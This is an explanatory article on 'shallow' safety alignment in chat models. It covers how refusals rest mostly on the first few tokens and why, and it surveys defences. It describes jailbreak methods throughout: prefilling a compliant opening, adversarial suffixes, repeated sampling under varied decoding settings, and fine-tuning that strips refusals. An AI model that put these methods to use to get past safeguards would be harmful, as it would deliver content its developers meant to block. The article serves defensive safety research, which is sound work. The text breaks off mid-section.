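# Making refusals last beyond the first tokens: deeper safety training and regularised fine-tuning as defences against jailbreaks

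## How do chat models refuse, and which attacks get past the refusal?

A chat model is a large language model trained to follow instructions and to refuse requests for help with things like malware, fraud or violence. A jailbreak is any method of getting the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks range from rewording a question to retraining the model. Several of the simplest change how the answer begins, which works because safety training seems to have most of its effect on the first few words. Researchers have proposed two kinds of defence. One trains the model to refuse at later points in an answer, even after it has started to comply. The other restricts any further training so that the words that open a refusal stay probable.

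### How a model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model takes in the user's request and the answer so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If x is the request and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product of conditional probabilities:

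π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "I" as the first token of its answer to a harmful request, and 0.95 to "cannot" as the token after "I". The probability that the answer opens with "I cannot" is then 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. The probability of each later token depends on the tokens before it. If the answer had opened with "Sure", the model would compute its next token from a text in which somebody has already agreed to help, and a refusal would be an odd continuation. The calculation is the same whoever wrote the earlier tokens.

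Refusals tend to be formulaic. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, began its replies to 96.1% of the harmful requests they tried with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began its replies to 96.7% of them with "I am unable".

### How training produces the refusal

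A developer first pre-trains a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has had no safety training. Qi and colleagues put 330 harmful requests to the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and 68.6% of Llama's answers and 85.4% of Gemma's were harmful. The rates were 0% and 2.1% for the aligned versions, which are the same models after training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

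That further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects example requests together with the answers it wants, refusals included, and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the product above:

loss = −ln π(y₁ | x) − ln π(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − ln π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

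A token that the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so training pushes hardest where the wanted token is improbable. The loss has a separate term for each position in the answer, so researchers can measure how much each position contributes to training, and a defence can treat early positions differently from late ones.

Two other methods use preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The chat model then trains to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty that keeps the chat model close to a reference copy (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model on the preferences themselves, without an explicit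 reward model (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

### How far apart two models are

The penalty in RLHF needs a measure of distance between two models, and so does almost every result about how deep safety training goes. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same tokens v it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

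If the vocabulary had only two tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure", the aligned model might respond to a harmful request by giving them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the base model gives 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence of the aligned model from the base model is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Further into the answer, the two models might give 0.6 and 0.4 against 0.5 and 0.5, a divergence of only 0.02. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The measure isn't symmetric, and swapping the two models in the first case gives 1.36, so careful researchers state which model comes first.

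For a real model, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Researchers compute it separately at each position, giving both models the same request and the same preceding tokens. A large value at the third token and a small one at the thirtieth would mean that safety training changed the model's behaviour at the third token but barely changed it at the thirtieth.

### Four ways past the refusal

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer in a compliant tone and lets the model continue. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can do this, and in 2024 at least one commercial provider offered prefilling as a feature for steering answers. In an adversarial suffix attack, the attacker adds a string to the end of the request. Qi and colleagues describe how a computer search usually finds a string that makes the answer more likely to open with agreement,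 which the attacker expects the harmful content to follow. The attacker can use the string with access only to the prompt, but the search often uses gradients, which require access to a model's weights.

Decoding-parameter attacks exploit the random draw that picks each token. Temperature flattens or sharpens the probability distribution over tokens; top-k limits the draw to the k most probable tokens; top-p limits it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. An attacker varies these settings and samples many answers until one is harmful. If each answer has an independent probability q of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. With a 1% chance per answer, an attacker who makes 90 attempts has about a 60% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

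Jailbreaks may not require unusual settings. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat with the wording unchanged and the temperature at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. With one answer per request, they counted no successes. With 100 answers per request, a judge model rated at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests, while the researchers' informal reading put the share at about 42%. This was a single run on one old, small model, but it suggests that refusals sometimes fail under ordinary settings.

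In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker changes the model itself by training the aligned model further on data that teaches it to comply, with the same cross-entropy loss that developers use. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small number of examples could remove most refusals, and that benign fine-tuning, on ordinary harmless data, also weakened them. A company adapting a chat model to its own documents could therefore weaken the model's refusals without intending to.

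| Attack | What the attacker must control | Does the model change? |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | The prompt and the start of the answer | No |
| Adversarial suffix | The prompt | No |
| Decoding-parameter | The prompt and the sampling settings | No |
| Fine-tuning | The training run or the weights | Yes |

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of access to training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it without limit. With a closed model, a customer may be able to upload data to the provider's fine-tuning service, but the provider runs the training. A defence that alters the training loss therefore suits closed models, since someone who has downloaded the weights can decline to use it.

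### Counting successful attacks

Studies of jailbreaks usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer under attack. When an attack tries each request several times, researchers commonly count the request as a success if any attempt worked. An ASR of 50% can then mean that half of all answers were harmful, or that half of the requests each produced one harmful answer in a hundred attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published ASR comparisons compare different quantities for reasons like this.

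Researchers also need a way to decide which answers are harmful. The simplest method is keyword matching, in which a program looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without them as a successful attack. The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that reads the request and scores the answer against written instructions. In their 2023 paper, Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the relevant company's usage policy, the request, the answer and a scale from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (it fulfils the request completely), and reported the share of answers that scored 5.

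Keyword matching and judge models can give very different ASRs. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. On three models, they measured an ASR of 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a judge model. They then read 50 of one model's answers to the attack and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

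Keyword matching can also mistake a harmful answer for a refusal. After harmful fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the 2023 experiments, keyword matching flagged 77.0% of answers as harmful, and the GPT-4 judge flagged 88.8%. Some answers supplied everything the user asked for and then added that the activity was illegal, and the program counted them as refusals because they contained the word "illegal". After one pass of benign fine-tuning, keyword matching flagged more answers than the judge did, 44.6% against 31.8%. In one case that only keyword matching flagged, the user asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, and the model wrote an article concluding that the evidence shows no link.

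Judge models also make errors. On 400 answers, the GPT-4 judge's division into harmful and harmless agreed well with its creators' own labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four other judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from models under attack, and found accuracy close to chance. On answers to unmodified requests, one widely used classifier was right between 45% and 58% of the time, depending on the model that answered, in a sample where guessing would score 50%. The labels cover only answers that an automated judge had already marked as harmful, which are the answers that make up an ASR. Accuracy over all answers would be higher, because those include plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right.

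The audit proposes multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. With a precision of one half, a reported 80% becomes 40%. In one of the audit's comparisons, an attack that relies on heavy sampling fell from the highest ASR to the lowest after this correction, because every extra sample is another chance for the judge to label a harmless response harmful. ASRs for decoding-parameter attacks may be inflated for the same reason.

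### The test requests

Three sets of harmful requests recur in this research. HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues built for their 2023 experiments, has 330 instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. The name stands for Human-Extended Policy-Oriented Harmful Instruction, according to *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026). The categories include malware and physical harm, but also political campaigning and tailored financial advice, so a "harmful" answer on HEx-PHI breaks a company's rules but may not be dangerous.

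AdvBench is older and cruder. A language model wrote its 520 requests, and Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 that ask for essentially the same thing. Many researchers now use a subset of 50 without duplicates. A good result on AdvBench may also not carry over to other requests. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports fine-tuned models that behaved safely on AdvBench but complied with other harmful instructions, and it introduces a new set of 400 direct requests for this reason.

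StrongREJECT, the replacement that Souly and colleagues proposed, combines 313 requests in six categories with a scoring method of its own. A judge model records whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

StrongREJECT gives a score of 0 to an answer that refuses, or that agrees eagerly but offers nothing useful. An answer rated 3 out of 5 for being specific and 5 out of 5 for being convincing scores 0.75. Souly and colleagues checked the method against people's ratings of 1,361 answers to 17 kinds of jailbreak. Keyword matching overrated the answers by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, and its ranking of the jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39). The StrongREJECT score was off by 0.01, and its ranking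 had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one.

An average StrongREJECT score gives partial credit, unlike an ASR, so papers that report one can't be compared directly with papers that report the other. Which models look unsafe also depends partly on the test set. When Hossain and colleagues tampered with open models and measured the damage on several benchmarks, the correlations between increases in the StrongREJECT score and increases on three other benchmarks ranged from 0.54 to 0.71.

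## What shows that refusal training changes mainly the first few tokens?

The main evidence comes from four measurements that Qi and colleagues made on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They posted the results in June 2024 and published them with the same figures at ICLR 2025. They use the term "shallow alignment" for the problem that safety training changes the base model's token probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to produce a basic refusal.

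Shallow training can look like a success. Let a be the probability that the answer to a harmful request opens with something other than a refusal, and let b be the probability that an answer with such an opening goes on to be harmful. If answers that open with a refusal never turn harmful, then

P(harmful answer) = a · b

Suppose a base model has a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, so that 72% of its answers are harmful. Training that lowers a to 0.001 and leaves b unchanged reduces the harmful share to 0.08%. An ordinary safety test couldn't distinguish this model from one with a much lower b. The difference would appear only when something pushed a back up.

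### Base models that continue a refusal

Over 96% of the aligned models' replies to harmful requests open with stock phrases. By itself, this is weak evidence that refusal training changes mainly the first few tokens, because a model could begin every refusal the same way and still be hard to divert later on. But it suggests an experiment, in which Qi and colleagues wrote the first words of a refusal for the base models and let them continue. The table gives the share of the 330 HEx-PHI requests that then received a harmful answer.

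| Opening words supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest opening, the base models were nearly as safe as the aligned ones, whose rates were 0% for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma with no opening supplied. Qi and colleagues think this is because text that begins with a refusal naturally continues without giving help, a pattern a model should already learn in pre-training. Safety training could therefore take a shortcut by only making a few opening words probable, since the base model would already supply the rest of the refusal.

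The experiment shows that the shortcut exists, but not that real safety training uses it. The base models also don't quite match the aligned ones. The 2024 version claims that "I cannot fulfill" is enough to make a base model as safe as an aligned model, but after that opening the Llama base model still gave harmful answers to 5.4% of requests, and the aligned model to none. After "I cannot", the rates were 16.4% and 0%. Safety training must therefore have changed what the model writes after the second word, at least in answers that begin as refusals.

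The scoring may also make the base models look safer than they are, because only answers with the judge's top score counted as harmful. Answers that went off topic or gave partial help would have counted as safe.

### The distance between the models at each token

To test whether refusal training changes mainly the first few tokens, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model at each token position in harmful answers to the 330 requests. Aligned models rarely write such answers, so the researchers got one for each request from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused after fine-tuning.

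For both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Once the context included part of a harmful answer, the aligned model's next-token predictions were much closer to the base model's. In terms of the formula above, training seems to have lowered a and changed b little.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turned this pattern into a formal definition. Write p for the distribution of answers in the safety-training data and y₍ₜ₎ for the first t tokens of an answer. Alignment is shallow if, for any small tolerances ε₁ and ε₂, there are positions t₁ ≤ t₂ such that

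KL( p(· | x, y₍ₜ₎) ‖ π_aligned(· | x, y₍ₜ₎) ) < ε₁ for t < t₁

‖ π_aligned(· | x, y₍ₜ₎) − π_base(· | x, y₍ₜ₎) ‖ < ε₂ for t > t₂

Up to token t₁, the model behaves as its safety training taught it to, and after token t₂ it behaves like the base model. Real models can only approximate this, and the definition doesn't specify how large t₂ can be and still count as "a few" tokens.

The KL measurement has two weaknesses as evidence. As Qi and colleagues point out, KL divergence does not measure safety. A high value at the fiftieth token would show that training had changed the model there, but not whether it had made the model safer. The harmful answers also came from a third model. Llama and Gemma might have phrased them differently, so the curve might look different on their own text.

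A more serious problem is that Qi and colleagues measured the divergence only on harmful answers. Aligned and base models also grow more alike over the course of harmless answers. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 1,000 examples, mostly general instructions. They checked how highly the base model ranked each token in the chat model's answers. The base model ranked the token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The KL divergence between the models again fell with position. The tokens that had shifted most were largely stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", along with words of refusal like "cannot" and "sorry".

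Some of the decline that Qi and colleagues found may have nothing to do with safety, because the text of a longer answer constrains what comes next more tightly, and any two competent models will then tend to agree. A fair test would run the same measurement on harmful and harmless material and compare the two curves.

*SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a training method for models that reason before they answer, and reports that the trained models' KL divergence from their base model stayed high throughout on safety data and was low on general data. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before it commits to an answer, and reports that the divergence between the trained and untrained models builds up during the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Both results come from the methods' own developers, but they suggest that a peak at the first tokens isn't inevitable.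 Which tokens diverge most seems to depend at least partly on what training rewards.

### Harmful answers after a harmful opening

The fourth measurement looks at behaviour. Qi and colleagues took the same 330 harmful answers, supplied the first k tokens of each to the aligned model, and let it write the rest. This is a prefilling attack with a controlled length. They give exact figures for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

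| Harmful tokens supplied | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |
| 80 | 48.2% |
| 160 | 47.9% |

Most of the damage comes from the first five tokens. Five tokens are only a few words, too few to hold much harmful information, so the jump from 0% to 42.1% probably comes from the missing refusal. Another 35 tokens add only 15 percentage points. The rate then falls somewhat, perhaps because a long prefill leaves the model less to add. (Other researchers have since tried prefills of hundreds of tokens.)

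This is better evidence of a safety problem than the KL curve, because it counts harmful answers directly. It also shows that b isn't as high as it could be, since 43% of the continuations didn't get the top harmfulness score even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer. Some may have been refusals, and others poor or incomplete answers. Without the same test on the base model, it's hard to say how much of that 43% is due to safety training. The base model's rate with no prefill, 68.6%, is only a rough guide.

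Qi and colleagues also favoured the attacker by leaving the system prompt empty, because this generally raises the attack success rate. A system prompt is the standing instruction an operator places before the user's request, and Llama-2's official one emphasises safety. Anyone who runs an open model can remove the system prompt, so the choice is realistic for open models but less so for a commercial service.

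Lyu and colleagues offer some evidence on why a model would continue either a refusal or a harmful answer once it has begun. They gave base models 256 harmful requests, each paired with both a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each token of the answer. In both Llama-2-7B and the newer Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off, for refusals and harmful answers alike. Base models seem to continue whichever kind of answer has been started, which fits the results on both refusal openings and prefilling. Lyu and colleagues also use this pattern to explain, in terms of gradient size, why training concentrates on early tokens.

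### One weakness behind several attacks

Prefilling, adversarial suffixes and varied decoding parameters can all work by raising a, the probability of an opening that isn't a refusal. If safety training has left b, the probability that the model complies after such an opening, high, then an attacker only needs to raise a.

Prefilling sets a to 1 because the attacker writes the opening. An adversarial suffix raises a through the prompt. Attackers usually search for a suffix that targets only the opening of the response. This would work poorly against a model that often recovered after a bad start, and Qi and colleagues argue that it works because the models seldom recover.

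Sampling attacks can succeed even when a is only slightly above zero. Suppose one answer in fifty opens without a refusal (a = 0.02) and half of those turn harmful (b = 0.5). Each answer then has the 1% chance of being harmful used in the earlier example, where 90 attempts succeed about 60% of the time. If b were 0.05 instead, the chance over 90 answers would be less than 9%, even though the model would open without a refusal just as often. Raising the temperature can help the attacker further, because it flattens the distribution and makes the usual refusal tokens less likely.

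If the explanation is right, the formula also implies that lowering b should make all three attacks succeed less often. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, and its ASR fell for all three. Fine-tuning attacks also fit the explanation, because they change the model's predictions most at the first few tokens.

Shallow alignment doesn't explain every jailbreak, as the introduction to the ICLR version acknowledges, although the abstract says that it "universally contributes" to several known vulnerabilities. In one of the additional tests, an attack that presents harmful requests as code had an ASR of 82.5% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model may simply have failed to recognise these requests as harmful, in which case *a* was high before anyone interfered with the opening. Training a model to recover from a bad start might help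 against such an attack, but it wouldn't teach the model to recognise the requests as harmful.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed an earlier idea with a confusingly similar name, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which style or format to use with users. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough to align a model. To test this, they fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. People who compared its answers with those of other models judged them as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.

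Only 13 of the 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malevolent, each paired with an answer that partly or fully rejected it. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. A little safety data evidently teaches a model to refuse some requests, though 30 prompts are a very small test.

The superficial alignment hypothesis is about where a model's knowledge comes from and predicts nothing about refusals or positions in an answer. Shallow alignment is about how far into an answer safety training has an effect, so either could be true without the other. A model might get all its knowledge from pre-training and still learn, from a few thousand examples, to stop and refuse at any point in an answer. Another model might learn new facts during alignment and still refuse only at the start.

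Qi and colleagues say their measurements support the older hypothesis, and Lin and colleagues say the same of theirs. The support is only partial. Training could change few token choices and still alter the model's knowledge, because one changed word can reverse the meaning of an answer. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that earlier studies showed that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, but not how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that terms like "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no precise definition in the debate, and proposes a stricter version of the hypothesis based on algorithmic information theory.

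Researchers don't always distinguish the two ideas. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the name "shallow alignment hypothesis" for the claim that some kinds of post-training change refusals and other visible behaviour more readily than knowledge and reasoning. That is closer to what Zhou and colleagues proposed. The survey finds the evidence compatible with this claim in selected models and settings, but warns against concluding that such training affects only style.

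### Newer models

Llama-2-7B dates from 2023 and Gemma-7B from early 2024, and both are small. Qi and colleagues chose them because they thought the safety training of these two families came closest to that of leading commercial models at the time. Developers have changed their methods since then, so the results may not hold for newer models.

Models remain vulnerable to prefilling. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested 50 models and found that prefilling worked against all major current open-weight models. Some commercial services may be exposed too. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, tested eight leading commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that features that let users write the start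 of an answer are a safety risk.

It is less certain whether newer models have the same underlying pattern of token probabilities. Later papers often assume they do. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) calls the opening tokens of a refusal "safety trigger tokens" and treats them as a learned shortcut, and *ShallowDefend* relies on the 2024 work when it describes current alignment as shallow. Shallow alignment would explain why prefilling succeeds, but prefilling could also succeed against a model whose training had changed later tokens in ways that didn't help.

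Comparisons with a base model are also harder to interpret if the base model already refuses. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) notes earlier evidence that base models refuse some harmful instructions, and *SafeEvo* (2026) measured refusal rates of 15% to 48% in models that had only been pre-trained. A low KL divergence late in an answer could mean that both models would continue the harmful text or that both would stop. Prefilling tests can distinguish these cases because they record what the model writes.

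## Why does ordinary safety training stop at the opening words?

Safety training changes the model less at the hundredth token than at the first, even though the refusals in the training data are complete answers and the cross-entropy loss has a term for every token in them. Researchers attribute this to what the training data leave out and to how small the gradient becomes at later positions.

### What the training data leave out

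Qi and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training does not account for how far into an answer a refusal can begin. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people have written, and people would not naturally write an answer that gives harmful instructions for a sentence and then refuses. The data therefore contain many examples of what to write after "I cannot" but almost none of what to write after twenty tokens of compliance.

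In RLHF, the model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. If the model has already learned to open with a refusal, its answers rarely have harmful openings, so it is rarely penalised for what it would write after one. Suppose *a* is the probability that an answer doesn't open with a refusal, and *b* is the probability that such an answer is harmful. When *a* is 0.9, halving *b* from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the harmful share of answers by 36 percentage points. When *a* is 0.001, the same improvement cuts it by only 0.04 points, and only one sampled answer in a thousand gives the model a chance to learn it.

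Qi and colleagues offer this as a high-level explanation. It fits their finding that a model resists attacks better after training on answers that begin harmfully and then refuse. It fits DPO less well, because the rejected answer in a DPO pair can be a complete harmful answer. Training then lowers the probability of harmful text at every position, although the training data still contains no refusals that start partway through a harmful answer.

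### Confident predictions and small gradients

Lyu and colleagues have a different explanation, which covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it confidently, so the later tokens have little left to teach. They call this property autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a dataset if, for every request x and answer y in the data and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c such that

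π_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₍ₜ₎) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

After position t_c, the model gives nearly all its probability to the token that actually comes next. This condition applies to both harmful answers and refusals. Because real answers are finite, any answer meets it trivially if t_c is placed at the end. The argument is therefore informative only if t_c comes early.

The next step concerns the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores for each token, called logits, into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

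pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax Jacobian, A, is the matrix that records how much each probability moves when each logit moves. Its diagonal entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and its other entries are −pᵢpⱼ. Lyu and colleagues prove that, beyond t_c,

‖A‖² < 2ε

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For any vector v of length 1, the quantity vᵀAv equals the variance of v's entries when each is drawn with its token's probability. A variance can't be negative, and this one can't exceed 1, so every eigenvalue of A lies between 0 and 1. Squaring such numbers never makes them larger, which gives

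‖A‖² = tr(A²) ≤ tr(A) = 1 − Σ pᵢ² ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε

If the logits themselves change at a limited rate as the weights change, the probabilities at late positions can only respond weakly to training.

The diagonal entry p(1 − p) shows the effect for a single token. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99, a factor of about 25. Because the loss is −log p, its gradient with respect to the token's logit has magnitude p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p.

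| Probability of the wanted token | Response to its logit, p(1 − p) | Push from the loss, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

Training pushes an improbable opening token such as "I" nearly as hard as possible, while a late refusal token that already has a probability of 0.99 gets almost no push. The bound also matters for harmful answers, which don't appear in supervised safety data. If the base model is confident about how a harmful answer continues, its predictions there will move little when training changes the weights to fit the opening tokens.

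Lyu and colleagues extend this from one update to K updates. Each update weakens the consistency slightly, and their theorem keeps the total change at late positions below a tolerance ε₂, provided that the learning rate η satisfies

η ≤ (√(ε + ε₂) − √ε) / (cKG)

Here G is an upper bound on the size of the loss gradient, and c depends on how sharply the late predictions can vary with the weights. Since K is in the denominator, longer training requires smaller steps, so the condition limits the total distance the weights can move.

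That cap is strict. With ε = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, if the opening tokens were no more sensitive to the weights than the late ones are allowed to be, the cap would also prevent any opening token's probability from moving by more than about 0.2. Real safety training changes the opening far more than that. The theorem doesn't limit sensitivity at the opening, and Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds there. They prove that late predictions change little under a limited amount of training, which is weaker than proving that ordinary training must be shallow.

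### Are late tokens really that predictable?

The token probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured in base models levelled off at what they describe as around 0.5, well below the near-certainty in the definition.

With ε = 0.5, the bound becomes ‖A‖² < 1, which is true of any probability distribution and so rules nothing out. The response of a token's probability to its logit, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 0.5. The loss gradient on the logit has magnitude 1 − p, which is still half its maximum. Because 1 − p is linear in p, an average probability of 0.5 gives an average magnitude of 0.5 however the individual values are spread. Late tokens would get a weaker signal than improbable opening tokens, perhaps half as strong, but still a substantial one.

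Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the data support only a "soft" version of the assumption. They point out that 0.5 is a high probability for one exact token in ordinary prose, where several wordings would do equally well. This is a reasonable partial defence, because if the remaining probability belongs mostly to other phrasings of the same refusal, the late gradient will mainly change which phrasing the model favours. But the explanation then depends on what the late gradient changes, and the theorem is only about the gradient's size.

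Qi and colleagues measured losses and gradients while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and found that both were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. This is good evidence that gradients concentrate where the target token is improbable. But this fine-tuning removes refusals, so the result doesn't establish what happens when a developer first trains a model to refuse.

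Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also attribute the problem to gradients, but they argue that early tokens receive stronger signals because they have shorter chains of dependency, and that the signal decays for tokens that depend on a longer context. This is less convincing for a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, because the loss at every position passes back through the same number of layers and the model can attend directly to any earlier token. A longer answer therefore doesn't by itself mean a weaker gradient.

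Bach and colleagues compared harmful and harmless text by counting the tokens to which a base model gave a higher probability than an aligned one did. The count fell from 45 at the earliest positions to 35 later on in harmful contexts, and from 30 to 25 in harmless ones. If these tokens marked places where safety training was incomplete, as they propose, one would expect more of them later in the answer. They attribute the high early count to competition during training. The result is also harder to interpret because the base model came from Llama 3.1 and the aligned model from Llama 3.

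### Where the harm is decided

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, starts from the objective of RLHF instead of the shape of the softmax. Suppose training minimises the expected harm of the model's answers, multiplied by a weight, plus the KL divergence from the base model. Let hₜ be the harm to expect from an answer once its first t tokens are known. Young proves that the contribution of position t to the gradient of expected harm is

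E[ Cov( hₜ, ∇ ln π(yₜ | x, y₍ₜ₋₁₎) ) ]

The second quantity in the covariance is the direction of weight change that would make token yₜ more probable. The covariance can be large, providing a training signal, when some choices of the next token lead to much more harm than others. If every choice leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero, even when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

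Young defines the harm horizon as the position after which the harm score is fully determined. Tokens beyond it contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm, so Young concludes that neither more data nor better optimisation will deepen alignment unless the objective changes.

Taken literally, the condition that the first few tokens settle the harm score is too strong to describe these models. A softmax gives every token some probability, so a model can always begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Under the condition, that answer would have to score as badly as one that carried on, and training a model to recover would be pointless. The prefilling results also show that the outcome remains open even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer.

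Young has a graded version of the result that survives this objection. It defines the harm information at a position as the average variance in hₜ that the token there accounts for, and shows that the gradient at that position is at most proportional to the square root of this quantity. The harm information at all positions adds up to the total variance of the harm score. Treating the opening as a single choice, and scoring each answer as 0 or 1, gives these figures for the models in the earlier example:

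| | Harm information in the opening | In everything after it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (a = 0.9, b = 0.8) | 0.058 | 0.144 |
| After the model learns to open with a refusal (a = 0.001, b = 0.8) | 0.00064 | 0.00016 |

Before training, most of the information in this example lies after the opening, spread over many tokens. The opening holds most of it only once the model has learned to refuse there, and by then there is little harm left to learn from at any position. This is close to Qi and colleagues' point about RLHF. It suggests that the order of training matters, because supervised fine-tuning usually teaches the model to open with a refusal before RLHF begins.

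The results on how far each position drifts from the base model start from the assumption that every position has its own parameters. In a real model, all positions share the same weights, so a change meant for the opening can also alter later predictions. Young argues that these side effects would be unrelated to harm. If so, an aligned model could differ measurably from its base model late in a harmful answer, yet be no more likely than its base model to switch to a refusal. Testing this would require measuring both the KL divergence and the probability of a refusal token at each position.

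Young also derives the effect of adding a training penalty for failing to start a refusal after harmful text. Beyond the harm horizon, a penalty of strength β adds β to the log-odds of a refusal token. If the base model gave such tokens a probability of 0.01, a penalty of strength 5 would raise that probability to about 0.6. The derivation assumes that training can set the probabilities at each position freely, and Young reports no experiments.

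### How deep would a refusal need to be?

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, ask how far into an answer safety training should reach. They treat a language model as a Markov chain, where the state is the text so far and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Some states are refusals, and training makes the model more likely to stay in them. A refusal state is absorbing if the model never leaves it, and δ-absorbing if the probability of leaving is at most δ.

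Their simplest example has two states:

| From | To refusal | To other text |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Other text | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each training step moves some probability in the top row from the right-hand entry to the left-hand one. The learning rate is 0.081, and each step is 0.9 times the size of the one before. After one step the top row is 0.773 and 0.227, and after two it is 0.839 and 0.161. For δ = 0.01, the theorem requires 65 steps, and Kao and colleagues report that the row is then approximately 1 and 0.

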